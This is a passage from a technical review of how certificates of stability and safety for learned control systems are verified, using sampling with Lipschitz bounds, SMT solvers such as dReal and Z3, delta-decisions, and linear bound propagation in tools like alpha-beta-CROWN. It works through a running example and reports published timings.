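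Using earlier results to choose each state does not help, because a run of identical values does not indicate where the peak is. Choosing states at random helps little. If the peak is in a randomly selected cell of the 100ⁿ in the grid, a method that examines a tenth of the cells misses it 90% of the time. The additional term in the running example is such a peak.

### Estimated Lipschitz constants

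The covering argument requires an upper bound on L. For a system without a formula, engineers often estimate L from data, typically from the steepest slope between sampled states, but that slope is only a lower bound.

A variant of the running example shows how an estimate of L from samples can fail. The variant has n = 4, a faulty cube with half-side 0.01 instead of 0.05, and a factor of 100 instead of 20, so the additional term still peaks at 1. The grid points for ρ = 0.01 are at −0.99, −0.97 and so on up to 0.99 along each axis. The points nearest to c then lie on the edge of the cube, where the additional term is zero, so every sample equals −2V and the steepest slope between any two samples is below 16. With L = 16, the samples have to be below −0.16, which is true of all samples farther than 0.3 from the target. The engineer concludes that V decreases at every state more than 0.35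 from the target, but at c, which is 0.5 from the target, V-dot is +0.5. The true L is about 100, so the samples needed to be below −1, and those around c are about −0.48.

In *Formally Verified Neural Lyapunov Function for Incremental Input-to-State Stability of Unknown Systems*, Basu, Dey and Jagtap (2025) train a network to prove that any two motions of an unknown system converge towards each other when they receive the same input. They accept the network if its worst value over the samples, plus a Lipschitz constant times the covering distance, is at most zero. This is a proof if the Lipschitz constant is correct. They limit the slope of their own network during training, but they let the user estimate the unknown system's constant from data. In that case, the formal verification claimed in the title depends on the estimate being correct.

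Hsieh and colleagues assume that L is known and suggest that methods for learning it could remove this assumption. Some of these methods come with a bound on the number of samples they need. Any such bound requires a further assumption, such as a limit on how fast the slope changes, because finite data can't rule out a steeper function between the samples.

### Random samples with a known slope

A known L can also turn a statistical limit into a claim about every state. Salamati and colleagues require the conditions to hold with a margin ε at the sampled states. If a condition failed at some state, it could not regain that margin within a distance ε/L, so the margin would be missing throughout a neighbourhood that fills a fraction of roughly (ε/L)ⁿ. They therefore draw enough samples for the scenario approach to exclude a fraction of that size. What remains is the confidence level, since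 an unlucky draw could still have missed the neighbourhood. (Their systems are subject to random noise, so some further confidence goes into estimating averages over the noise.)

The sample count again grows exponentially with n. For four state variables, ten coefficients, ε/L = 0.01 and a β of one in a million, the formula requires about 3.8 billion samples, compared with 100 million grid points.

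*Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026) gives a bound that seems to require less. Cirrincione and Fagiolini train a Lyapunov network for robot arms and state that, with probability 1 − η, the largest violation in the region is at most the average violation over N random samples plus a constant times (log(1/η)/N)^(1/(n+2)).

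This bound cannot hold in general. As N grows, the last term goes to zero and the sample average approaches the true average, so the bound would imply that the largest violation is no greater than the average one. In the running example with n = 4, V-dot rises to 0.5, while the average of its positive part over the box is below 0.2 millionths. The proof misapplies Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the gap between a sample average and its expected value. The proof uses it to limit the gap between the sample average and the violation at one fixed state.

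The argument works if it uses the largest sampled value instead of the average, which makes it the covering argument with random points. For n = 4, about 3.2 billion random samples put at least one in each of the 100 million grid cells, with a one-in-a-million chance of missing a cell. A sample may sit in the corner of its cell, so V-dot must be below zero by twice the margin.

The published rate is already slow. For the two-joint arm, with ten state variables, halving the last term takes 4,096 times as many samples. For the seven-joint arm that Cirrincione and Fagiolini also simulated, with 35 variables, it takes about 140 billion times as many. They call the rate vacuous above ten dimensions.

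### Sampling more densely where the margin is thin

The lower bound describes a worst case, in which V-dot is below zero by the same small margin everywhere. For most certificates, V-dot is far below zero over much of the region, where a few samples cover a large area.

Hsieh and colleagues exploit this for black-box systems, whose velocity they can measure at any chosen state but whose formula they do not know. They do know the formula for V, so only the velocity is uncertain between samples. If the measured velocity at a sample s is y, and L now limits the slope of the closed loop's velocity, then at a nearby state x

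V-dot(x) ≤ ∇V(x) · y + |∇V(x)| · L · |x − s|.

The program divides the region into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, with samples at the corners. For each triangle, an SMT solver searches for a state at which none of the corner samples gives a negative upper limit on V-dot, the rate of change of V. If the solver finds none, V decreases throughout the triangle. If it finds one, the program measures the velocity there and uses it to calculate V-dot. If V-dot is zero or positive, the program rejects V and fits a new candidate. Otherwise, it adds the state as a new corner, which makes the surrounding triangles smaller.

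On the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-dimensional test system, this took 479 samples. Earlier work used 9 million evenly spaced samples to cover roughly the same region. The largest triangle was about 25 times as wide as the smallest. A path-following controller for a car needed 829 samples.

The savings shrank as the region grew. On one two-dimensional benchmark, the count rose from 96 samples for a region of radius 1 to 116,843 for radius 5, and at radius 10 the program reached its limit of 500,000 without a proof. A three-dimensional benchmark reached the limit even at radius 1. The method also failed on an inverted pendulum with a neural network controller. The network's response was so steep that L was about 10,000, compared with 10 to 100 for the other systems in that group. The program stopped after 78,182 samples, when its triangles had shrunk below the chosen minimum size,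 although a solver with access to the equations confirmed that the candidate was valid. Engineers most need the check for learned controllers with steep responses like this one.

The method also requires the engineer to be able to start the system in any state the program selects. This is easy in a simulator but can be difficult or impossible on a physical machine.

### Covering the region with trajectories

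The margin is always thin near the target, and a uniform grid needs most of its points just to meet the requirement there. Siegelmann, Paganini and Mallada (2026), in *Stability Analysis and Data-driven Verification via Recurrent Lyapunov Functions*, reduce the number of points by proving a different condition. V may rise for a while, as long as at some time t within a fixed horizon it is at most e^(−αt) times its starting value, for a chosen decay rate α. They show that if the system converges exponentially at a rate faster than α, the plain distance to the target meets this condition for a long enough horizon, so the engineer can use that distance as V instead of searching for one.

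One simulated trajectory can settle the condition for a whole ball of starting states. Let φ(t, x) be the state at time t of the motion that starts at x, with the target at the origin, and let L limit how fast neighbouring motions separate. Motions that start within r of x are within r · e^(Lt) of φ(t, x) at time t. The condition holds for all of them if, at some t within the horizon,

e^(αt) · (|φ(t, x)| + r · e^(Lt)) ≤ |x| − r,

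provided that the motions are also back inside the region at that time.

The right side shows that r must be smaller than the distance to the target. Covering the region with balls of one size, small enough for the innermost states, would take about (R/ε)ⁿ balls, where R is the radius of the region and ε is the radius of the neighbourhood excluded around the target. Siegelmann and colleagues instead divide the region into rings. Ring widths and ball sizes shrink by the same fixed factor from each ring to the next one inward, so every ring needs about the same number of balls. The number of rings, and therefore of trajectories, grows only with the logarithm of R/ε.

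The number of trajectories needed per ring still grows exponentially with n. In the most favourable case, where the closed loop converges extremely fast, the bound for R/ε = 100 is about 120 million trajectories for n = 6 and 1.3 trillion for n = 10. Using balls of one size would take around 10¹² and 10²⁰ balls, respectively. For a slower system, where λ is the true convergence rate and λ − α is half of λ + L, the bound rises to about 170 billion and 1.5 × 10¹⁷ trajectories, even if no motion overshoots. These are upper limits, and a program that splits balls only where a check fails may need far fewer trajectories.

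In tests on three-dimensional systems, Siegelmann and colleagues proved faster convergence with their method than with SOSTOOLS, a program that finds polynomial Lyapunov functions by convex optimisation. Their method took 131 seconds on the most nonlinear of these systems, while SOSTOOLS took 633. On two-dimensional systems, SOSTOOLS took about a second and their method took between 8 and 103 seconds. They also ran their method on coupled oscillators with two to six state variables.

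These results are consistent with the lower bound because the method relies on more than L. It also requires the closed loop to converge exponentially, which makes the margin grow with distance from the target. Its conclusion is weaker too, since it shows that the system eventually ends up within a small neighbourhood of the target, but not that it converges to it. Although the method works from trajectories, L has to be a true bound, and in these tests the researchers derived it from the equations.

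With a correct L, the method allows V to rise briefly, as almost Lyapunov functions do, but it would not accept the running example. A trajectory that starts at the false equilibrium never gets closer to the target, so no ball containing that state can pass.

### Known structure

Knowing the form of the function reduces the number of samples most. If V-dot is known to be a weighted sum of squares and products of the coordinates, as it is for the intended controller, then in six dimensions it has 21 weights. So 21 well-chosen measurements determine V-dot everywhere, compared with the 10¹² points the grid needed, and the eigenvalues of the matrix of weights determine its sign. Samari and colleagues describe several methods that also rely on known structure. Some recover the behaviour of a system of known form from a single recorded trajectory, if the trajectory is varied enough. Others use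 monotonicity, which means that trajectories that start in a certain order stay in that order, so the extreme trajectories enclose the rest.

For a learned controller, such an assumption is hard to justify from samples. In the running example, 21 measurements outside the faulty cube match the intended controller's V-dot exactly, and so would a million more outside it. But the network's weights contain the additional term, so a method that works from the formula can find the violation without sampling a point where it occurs.

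## Proof with SMT solvers

To use an SMT solver, an engineer combines the formulas for V, the controller and the dynamics into one formula that describes a counterexample. The solver then checks whether any state satisfies that formula.

### The counterexample query

For the decrease condition in the running example, the query asks for a state x that satisfies three constraints:

- −1 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 for every coordinate;
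- V(x) ≥ 0.01;
- V-dot(x) ≥ 0.

The second constraint leaves out the states within 0.1 of the target, which need a separate analysis, as they did with samples.

If the solver returns "unsat", no state satisfies all three constraints, which proves the decrease condition on the rest of the box. If it returns "sat", it also returns a state that satisfies them, which is a counterexample. If it runs out of time, the engineer learns nothing about the certificate.

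Any condition of the form "if P, then Q" becomes the query "P and not Q". For the barrier B = 1 − V, the query is V(x) = 1 and V-dot(x) ≥ 0. The surface V = 1 enters the query as an equation, so nobody has to generate states on it.

SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories. One part of an SMT solver uses the formula's logical structure to select a combination of inequalities that would make the formula true. Another part, the theory solver, checks whether any real numbers satisfy that combination. ReLU networks suit this method because each unit has two cases. But a network with 60 units has up to 2⁶⁰ combinations of cases, so the solver has to rule out most of them many at a time.

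### Which queries a solver can decide

Alfred Tarski proved in the mid-twentieth century that an algorithm can always decide whether real numbers satisfy a formula made of polynomial equations and inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not". The running example can be written as such a formula because V-dot is a polynomial on each piece of the ReLU network. The solver Z3 has a complete procedure for these formulas, but the worst-case running time of such procedures grows extremely fast with the number of variables.

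No algorithm can decide every query that uses the sine function and unbounded variables. The equation sin(πx) = 0 holds exactly when x is a whole number, so a formula with sines can state that a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, and no algorithm can decide whether that is true for every equation. This argument relies on sine having infinitely many zeros, so it doesn't apply to bounded regions or to tanh, a smooth S-shaped function that many networks use instead of ReLU. Even on bounded regions, a program that approximates sine or tanh can show that two numbers differ but not that they are exactly equal, so it cannot decide borderline cases.

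Solvers also differ in which formulas they accept. One barrier condition that Cao and colleagues tested contains a cosine and covers the whole plane. Z3 and another solver, Yices, do not support cosines, while dReal does but needs finite bounds on every variable. A fourth solver, cvc5, accepted the query but gave no answer within the 30-second limit.

### Interval arithmetic

dReal handles sines, tanh and similar functions by computing with intervals instead of numbers. To add two intervals, it adds their lower ends and their upper ends. To multiply them, it takes the smallest and largest of the four products of their ends. It rounds lower ends down and upper ends up, so rounding errors cannot make an interval too narrow. The result is a range that is guaranteed to contain V-dot at every state in a box.

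For n = 2, the squares of the coordinates in the box [0.9, 1] × [0, 0.1] lie in [0.81, 1] and [0, 0.01], so V lies in [0.81, 1.01] and −2V in [−2.02, −1.62]. Every state in the box is at least 0.4 from c in the first coordinate, so the additional term is zero. V-dot is therefore between −2.02 and −1.62, so the box contains no counterexample.

The additional term acts on the square box [0.45, 0.55] × [−0.05, 0.05]. On this box, −2V lies in [−0.61, −0.405], and the additional term, 40 · x₁ · max(0, 0.05 − d), lies between 0 and 40 · 0.55 · 0.05 = 1.1. The bounds on their sum are −0.61 and about 0.70, so the solver cannot determine whether the box contains a counterexample and has to split it.

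The true maximum of V-dot on this box is 0.5, at c. The interval bound is higher because it combines the value of −2V at x₁ = 0.45 with the additional term at x₁ = 0.55, although no state has both values of x₁. Interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable in a formula as an unrelated quantity, which is known as the dependency problem.

Smaller boxes reduce the error. In a box of half-side 0.001 around c, −2V is at least −0.502 and the additional term is at least 39.92 · 0.5 · 0.049, or about 0.978. V-dot is then at least 0.476 throughout the box, so every state in it is a counterexample.

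### Branch and prune

dReal applies these bounds in a loop that starts with the whole region as a single box:

1. Take a box from the list.
2. Prune it, which means using the constraints to cut away parts that cannot contain a solution.
3. If nothing is left, discard the box.
4. If what is left is smaller than a set size, stop and report it.
5. Otherwise, split it in two and put both halves on the list.

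If the list becomes empty, the answer is "unsat".

In the running example with n = 2, V-dot lies between −6 and 2 on the full square, and pruning removes nothing. The solver splits the square at x₁ = 0. On the left half the additional term is zero, so V-dot ≥ 0 requires −2V ≥ 0. Only the origin satisfies this, and the constraint V ≥ 0.01 excludes the origin, so the solver discards the left half.

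Suppose the solver then splits the right half at x₁ = 0.5. On the outer piece, V is at least 0.25, so a counterexample needs an additional term of at least 0.5. Since x₁ is at most 1, max(0, 0.05 − d) must be at least 0.5/40 = 0.0125, so d can be at most 0.0375. This step shrinks the piece from [0.5, 1] × [−1, 1] to [0.5, 0.5375] × [−0.0375, 0.0375]. Repeating it with the new limits shrinks the piece to about [0.5, 0.526] × [−0.026, 0.026].

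The solver splits the inner piece once more, at x₁ = 0.25. It then rules out the part nearer the origin and shrinks the other part to about [0.472, 0.5] × [−0.028, 0.028]. After three splits, the solver has ruled out more than 99.9% of the square, and the two remaining boxes tightly enclose the violating region.

The method also works in higher dimensions. For n = 10, a solver that always halves the longest side would need about ten thousand boxes to isolate the violating region, compared with about 10¹⁶ random samples. The barrier query is easier because it needs no splits. With V = 1, V-dot ≥ 0 requires an additional term of at least 2, which is possible only if x₁ = 1 and d = 0. Since d is 0 only at c, where x₁ = 0.5, pruning eliminates the whole region.

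Pruning works this well because the example's formula is short and its faulty term is separate from the others. A trained network's behaviour depends on many neurons, so each constraint removes much less of a box.

A run that ends in "unsat" leaves a list of discarded boxes that together cover the region, with the reason for discarding each. *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) describes how dReal writes out this list as a logical proof that a separate theorem prover can check.

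### Delta-decisions

If V-dot comes very close to zero without reaching it, the solver could keep splitting boxes for a very long time. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, resolved this by letting the solver loosen every constraint by a small positive tolerance δ, which the engineer chooses. An equation f = 0 becomes |f| ≤ δ, and V-dot ≥ 0 becomes V-dot ≥ −δ.

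Their theorem covers queries over bounded regions, built from functions that a program can compute to any desired accuracy. These include polynomials, exponentials, sines, maxima and the solutions of well-behaved differential equations. For every such query and every positive δ, an algorithm exists that always stops with one of two correct answers:

- "unsat": no state satisfies the original query;
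- "delta-sat": some state satisfies the loosened query.

When both statements are true, the algorithm may give either answer.

An "unsat" answer applies to the original query, so it proves the certificate's condition exactly. A "delta-sat" answer shows only that V-dot reaches at least −δ somewhere. With δ = 0.0001, the solver must answer "delta-sat" for a false certificate whose V-dot peaks at 0.5, and "unsat" for a true one whose V-dot never exceeds −0.001. If V-dot peaks at −0.00005, the certificate is true, but the solver may still answer "delta-sat".

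The proof of the theorem resembles the covering argument for samples, except that the limit on the slope, which samples alone could not supply, comes from the formulas. The algorithm uses this limit to choose a grid so fine that no function in the query changes by more than δ/4 between a state and the nearest grid point. It then evaluates the functions at every grid point to within δ/8. Suppose the query is a single equation, f = 0. If the computed |f| is at least δ/2 at every grid point, f cannot be zero anywhere, and the algorithm returns "unsat". If the computed |f| is below δ/2 at some grid point, the true |f| there is below δ, and the algorithm returns "delta-sat".

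Such a grid is far too large for practical use, so dReal uses branch and prune instead. Gao and colleagues derived conditions under which branch and prune gives the same guarantee. They also showed that the problem is NP-complete with exponentials and trigonometric functions, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

Gao and colleagues consider a "delta-sat" result useful in itself because a system that a tiny perturbation would make unsafe can hardly count as safe. This argument is persuasive when the query describes the system's behaviour directly. It is weaker for certificates because δ perturbs the value of V-dot, not the physical system. A robustly stable system can have a certificate with a small margin, and multiplying V by 1,000 would make that margin 1,000 times as large without changing the system.

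After a "delta-sat" answer, the engineer can evaluate V-dot at states in the reported box. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* does this by sampling around the box and keeping only the states that violate the conditions used in training. If the engineer finds no counterexample there, running the solver again with a smaller δ may show whether one exists, but the run will take longer.

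### Quadratic certificates

The fastest proofs are for certificates that are quadratic polynomials. Liu, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2024) studied control Lyapunov functions in *Formally Verified Physics-Informed Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*. At every state except the target, some input makes such a function V decrease. The solver can check this without searching over inputs if the system has the form x-dot = a(x) + b(x)u. The rate of change of V is then ∇V · a + (∇V · b)u, so wherever ∇V · b is not zero, a large enough input of the right sign makes V decrease. The solver therefore needs to check only the states where ∇V · b = 0, and a counterexample is such a state, other than the target, with ∇V · a ≥ 0.

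Z3 proved this condition over the entire state space in about 20 milliseconds for a Van der Pol oscillator, which has two state variables, and for a pair of masses on springs, which has four. For six masses, with twelve state variables, the proof took less than a second. These systems are polynomial, and only the first spring in the chain of masses is nonlinear.

The equations for an inverted pendulum include a sine, which Z3 does not accept. Liu and colleagues replaced the sine with polynomials that provably lie above and below it. Z3 then took 10 milliseconds to prove that a quadratic function is a valid stability certificate for all states. Other researchers had trained a network with 1,545 parameters for the same pendulum, but it was valid only locally.

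These proofs show that a stabilizing controller exists if the input can be as large as necessary, but not that a particular learned controller stabilizes the system or that the motor is strong enough. Some design questions do not simplify in this way, such as whether one fixed set of controller parameters works for every state. *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) extended delta-decisions to such questions by combining interval methods with numerical optimisation and a search for counterexamples.

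### Neural Lyapunov functions

Jun Liu's group at the University of Waterloo has published detailed timings for neural certificates. (This is not the Liu of the almost Lyapunov theorem.) The group trains networks to satisfy Zubov's equation,

W-dot(x) = −Ψ(x) · (1 − W(x)),

where Ψ is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. Its solution W is a Lyapunov function that rises from 0 at the target to 1 at the edge of the region of attraction, so W < 1 describes the whole region. For the earlier one-dimensional example, x-dot = −x + x³, one solution is W = x², which is below 1 exactly on the region of attraction. Training penalises the network for missing the equation at sampled states, an approach known as physics-informed learning. The trained network satisfies the equation only approximately, so it still needs a proof.

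*LyZNet* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2024) describes a Python tool that builds the proof from nested sets. Near the target, the tool uses a quadratic function and the linearised dynamics to prove that a small ellipsoid lies in the region of attraction. It then uses a dReal query to show that motions from a larger ellipsoid reach the smaller one. For the network W, it looks for two levels, c₁ < c₂. It uses one query to show that W decreases wherever its value is between c₁ and c₂, and another to show that every state with W ≤ c₁ is in the larger ellipsoid. If the set W ≤ c₂ also does not touch the edge of the box, every motion that starts in it converges to the target.

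In the earlier study *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023) compared networks of different shapes on a Van der Pol oscillator. They trained each shape in three ways and verified the results with dReal on a laptop.

| Hidden layers and neurons per layer | Parameters | Verification time | Share of the region of attraction proven |
|---|---|---|---|
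| 2 layers of 10 | 151 | 24–46 seconds | 85–87% |
| 2 layers of 30 | 1,051 | 9–53 minutes | 92–94% |
| 3 layers of 10 | 261 | 2.3–14 hours | 93–96% |

Tripling the width of the two-layer network made verification take 22 to 70 times as long. Adding a third layer of ten neurons instead made it take 350 to 1,100 times as long, although the three-layer network has only a quarter as many parameters as the widened one.

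Some of this difference may come from the larger proven regions. Near the edge of the region of attraction, 1 − W approaches zero, and by Zubov's equation so does W-dot, which leaves a smaller margin to prove. But on a second system, with polynomial dynamics, the proofs covered about 85% of the region for both of the larger networks. They took 50 minutes for the three-layer network and 5 minutes for the wide two-layer one, so depth added time even when the proven regions were about the same size. Proof time also depended on how Liu and colleagues had trained the networks, and differed by up to a factor of six between networks of the same shape in the main comparison.

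Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions*, applied the method to more systems, again on a laptop.

| System | State variables | Network | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator, moderate nonlinearity | 2 | 2 layers of 30 | 16 minutes |
| Van der Pol oscillator, strong nonlinearity | 2 | 2 layers of 30 | 7 minutes |
| Two-machine power system | 2 | 2 layers of 30 | 56 minutes |
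| Weakly nonlinear test system | 10 | 1 small layer | 6 minutes |
| Ten coupled Van der Pol oscillators | 20 | 3 layers of 10 for each oscillator | 13 hours |

The ten-dimensional proof was quicker than the two-dimensional ones because Liu and colleagues deliberately kept that network simple. The region proven with it was smaller than the region proven with an ordinary quadratic function. On the power system, whose dynamics contain a sine, the region proven with the neural certificate covered 82.5% of the region of attraction, compared with 18.5% for a sixth-degree polynomial found by convex optimisation.

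dReal did not handle the 20-dimensional system as one query. Each oscillator has two state variables and its own network, and a further argument limits how much the oscillators can disturb one another. This works because the coupling is weak and each oscillator has direct links to only a few others. Liu and colleagues consider a single query for all 20 variables beyond current SMT solvers.

### Why depth is expensive

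The dependency problem gets worse in a network. The ReLU version of the running example computes |x₁ − 0.5| as the sum of max(0, x₁ − 0.5) and max(0, 0.5 − x₁). When x₁ ranges over [0, 1], each term lies between 0 and 0.5, so interval arithmetic bounds the sum between 0 and 1. The true sum never exceeds 0.5, because the two units are never active together.

In a trained network, nearly every first-layer neuron depends on every state variable. A second-layer neuron adds up their outputs, and interval arithmetic bounds the sum as if each output could take its worst value independently of the others. The resulting ranges are too wide, and the third layer widens them further. The decrease condition also contains the gradient of V, which by the chain rule multiplies contributions from every layer, so the overestimates in those contributions compound.

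The solver can compensate for the overestimate only by splitting boxes into smaller ones. On small boxes, the overestimate shrinks roughly in proportion to box width. If an extra layer makes the overestimate ten times as large, the boxes must be ten times as narrow wherever the margin is small. Those regions then need about 100 times as many boxes in two dimensions and 10¹⁰ times as many in ten.

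Nonlinear dynamics have a similar effect because they add more functions of the same variables to the formula. This may be why a longer time limit often doesn't help much. Cao and colleagues ran SMT solvers on 81 fixed certificates that their full method had already proven, so all were valid. The solvers proved 58 with a limit of 30 seconds per condition, and raising the limit to 15 minutes added only one.

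Liu and colleagues recommend that networks verified with dReal have at most two hidden layers of 30 neurons or three of 10, and they call SMT verification of networks a bottleneck. A larger network could approximate the region of attraction more closely, but dReal might not be able to prove anything about it.

### Learned controllers

When the controller is also learned, its formula becomes part of V-dot, and the solver has to bound both networks together. In their study of control Lyapunov functions, Liu and colleagues avoided a second network by computing the controller from the gradient of the learned function W. W had two layers of 30 tanh neurons, and the system was a Van der Pol oscillator with a control input. dReal first proved that some input makes W decrease, up to the level W = 0.8334. It then proved that the input chosen by this controller makes W decrease, up to W = 0.8317. The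 controller is therefore proven to stabilize the system on almost the whole set where stabilization was proven possible.

*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* uses separate networks for the controller and V, each with one hidden layer of tanh neurons. Besides the levitated iron ball, dReal proved the conditions for the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, and for an inverted pendulum, in both cases outside a small ball around the target. The Lorenz system has three state variables and used 80 neurons in each network, while the pendulum has two state variables and used 50.

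The pendulum query was more demanding because the researchers had identified the pendulum's equations from noisy measurements. They added two terms to the decrease condition so that it covers every model consistent with the data and an assumed limit on the noise. A single "unsat" result then proves the condition for all those models.

Training aims for V-dot ≤ −ε|x|², where the chosen constant ε sets the margin, and the paper warns that a margin below the solver's tolerance δ can stall the proof. For the Lorenz system, ε was 0.01 and the excluded ball had radius 0.1, so the required margin at the ball's surface was 0.0001, the same as δ. For the iron ball system, the excluded ball had radius 0.04 and the margin at its surface was 0.000016, about a sixth of δ. Meeting the training target therefore did not guarantee an "unsat" answer in either case. dReal still returned "unsat" for both systems,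 and because that answer is exact, the tolerance does not weaken the result.

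## Proof with interval and linear bounds on neural networks

A neural network is a chain of simple steps, mostly weighted sums and ReLUs. A program can follow a whole box of states through these steps and compute guaranteed limits on every intermediate value. If the final upper limit on V-dot is below zero, the decrease condition holds at every state in the box. This method, called bound propagation, was developed for large image classifiers and now proves certificates that are too large for dReal.

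### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation uses interval arithmetic to compute a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, layer by layer. Because ReLU is nondecreasing, applying it to the bounds on its input gives the bounds on its output.

The limits are always correct, but they can be far too wide. Consider a network with two hidden neurons,

f(x) = max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x), for x between −1 and 1.

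The first neuron lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the interval for f runs from 0 − 1 = −1 to 2 − 0 = 2. The true range is 0 to 1, because f rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from −1 to 0, then stays at 1 as both neurons grow at the same rate. For f to equal 2, the first neuron would need x = 1 while the second needed x ≤ 0. Interval arithmetic includes this impossible case because it uses only each neuron's limits, not the fact that both depend on the same x.

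*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) notes that interval methods often give bounds too wide to be useful on large domains. This is another instance of the dependency problem.

### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation keeps track of x. Each neuron gets two linear functions, one that is never above its output and one that is never below it. Weighted sums are already linear, so only the ReLU needs approximating. Let y be the weighted sum that enters the ReLU, and suppose y lies between l and u:

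- if l ≥ 0, the output is exactly y;
- if u ≤ 0, the output is exactly 0;
- if l < 0 < u, the output is at most u(y − l)/(u − l) and at least αy, for any slope α between 0 and 1.

A neuron of the last kind is unstable on the box, because some states switch it on and others switch it off.

In the example, x + 1 is never negative, so the first neuron is exactly x + 1. The second neuron is unstable, with l = −1 and u = 1, and lies between αx and (x + 1)/2. Subtracting gives

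(x + 1)/2 ≤ f(x) ≤ 1 + (1 − α)x.

The left side is never below 0. With α = 1 the right side is 1, so the linear bounds recover the true range. With α = 0 the right side reaches 2, which is no better than the interval bound. α-CROWN, a version of the method, therefore adjusts the slopes by gradient descent. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a correct bound, so a poor choice only makes the bound looser.

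Linear bounds also correct the overestimate in the earlier calculation of |x₁ − 0.5| as the sum of two ReLUs. For x₁ between 0 and 1, the linear upper bounds on the two neurons are x₁/2 and (1 − x₁)/2. They add up to 0.5, the true maximum, whereas interval arithmetic gave 1.

In a deeper network, the program works backwards from the output. To bound the output from below, it replaces each neuron in the last layer with its lower line if the neuron's weight is positive and its upper line if the weight is negative. This leaves a linear expression in the neurons of the layer before, and the program repeats the step until only the state variables remain:

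F(x) ≥ a · x + b for every x in the box.

A linear function is easy to minimize over a box because each coordinate takes the lower end of its range if its coefficient is positive and the upper end if it is negative. The program cancels opposing terms before it substitutes any limits on x.

The lines for each ReLU depend on the bounds l and u, so the program must compute these first. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) describes two ways to do this. CROWN-IBP uses a quick interval pass, while CROWN runs the backward procedure once for each hidden layer, which is slower but gives tighter bounds. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists seven successive methods, starting with CROWN, that the verifier α,β-CROWN builds on.

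### Bounding V-dot itself

The same method can bound the whole decrease condition. In discrete time, V(g(x)) − V(x) is a longer chain of steps, and the program needs bounding lines for each new operation. For example, it bounds a sine with tangents and lines through two points on the curve.

In continuous time, the program must also bound the gradient of V, which is a product of the layers' weights and the slopes of their activation functions. Li and colleagues explain how α,β-CROWN adds the steps of this calculation to the chain and bounds them like the other steps. The last step multiplies the gradient by the velocity g(x).

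Products need bounding planes of their own. Suppose x is at least l and w is at most u. Then (x − l)(u − w) ≥ 0, and expanding this gives

xw ≤ ux + lw − lu.

The right side is linear in x and w. Three similar inequalities give a second upper plane and two lower planes, and the four planes together are called the McCormick envelope.

The running example shows the benefit. On the square [0.45, 0.55] × [−0.05, 0.05], interval arithmetic could only limit V-dot to about 0.70. Write w for max(0, 0.05 − d), which lies between 0 and 0.05. The inequality gives x₁w ≤ 0.05x₁ + 0.45w − 0.0225, which is at most 0.05x₁, so the additional term 40x₁w is at most 2x₁. The other part of V-dot is −2x₁² − 2x₂². Its first term lies below its tangent at x₁ = 0.5, which is 0.5 − 2x₁, and its second is never positive. Adding these,

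V-dot ≤ (0.5 − 2x₁) + 2x₁ = 0.5.

This bound equals the maximum of V-dot, which occurs at c, because the square is centred on c. On most other boxes, the bound would be larger than the maximum.

Gradients are often the hardest part to bound tightly. On a box where a ReLU is unstable, its slope is 0 at some states and 1 at others. Linear bounds can't match this jump, so the program has to allow every slope from 0 to 1, however small the box is. In a deep network, the bound on V-dot may then cover combinations of slopes that no state produces.

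Smooth activations such as tanh avoid the jump, but their slopes are still hard to bound tightly. In *Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say that loose gradient bounds limit the size of network that CROWN-based methods can handle, and they derive tighter bounds from the shape of the activation function. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* instead limits the curvature of the whole expression, and its verifier combines that limit with a Taylor expansion on each box.

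Linear bounds on the gradient have an advantage over intervals. *Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation* (2024) carried linear bounds through the product of the gradient and the dynamics for ReLU barrier functions. In tests on several robot models, this verified more than interval-based methods and took less time.

The neighbourhood of the target still needs separate treatment. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) uses a mathematical argument there and a solver for the rest of the region. It proves its examples with both dReal and α,β-CROWN.

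### Branch and bound

On a large box, even linear bounds are usually too loose to decide whether the condition holds, so the program splits the box and bounds each piece separately. Li and colleagues describe how α,β-CROWN usually proceeds. It first runs a gradient search for a counterexample. If it finds none, it bounds the whole region in one pass. If that is inconclusive, it splits the region and keeps searching for counterexamples in the smaller pieces.

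The simplest rule is to halve the longest side. A better rule uses the linear bound a · x + b, which the program has already computed, and splits the coordinate with the largest product of |aᵢ| and side length, since the bound varies most in that direction.

The program can also discard a piece without proving anything about V-dot. If the decrease condition has to hold only where V lies between c₁ and c₂, the program discards a piece once its bounds show that V is below c₁ throughout, above c₂ throughout, or decreasing throughout.

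The program can also split on a neuron. In the two-neuron example, splitting the second neuron into "off" (x ≤ 0) and "on" (x ≥ 0) makes f exactly x + 1 on the first piece and 1 on the second. In a deep network, the states that switch a neuron on do not form a box, so the program needs another way to use the condition that the neuron's input y is at least 0. β-CROWN subtracts βy, with β ≥ 0, from the function F that it is bounding. Wherever y ≥ 0, F is at least F − βy, so a lower bound on F − βy over the whole box is also a lower bound on F at the states where the neuron is on. The program adjusts β to make this bound as high as possible.

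The search ends when every piece is settled, a counterexample is found or time runs out. Yarbrough and colleagues point out that a single pass of α,β-CROWN is fast but can fail to prove a true certificate, while the exhaustive search can be prohibitively slow.

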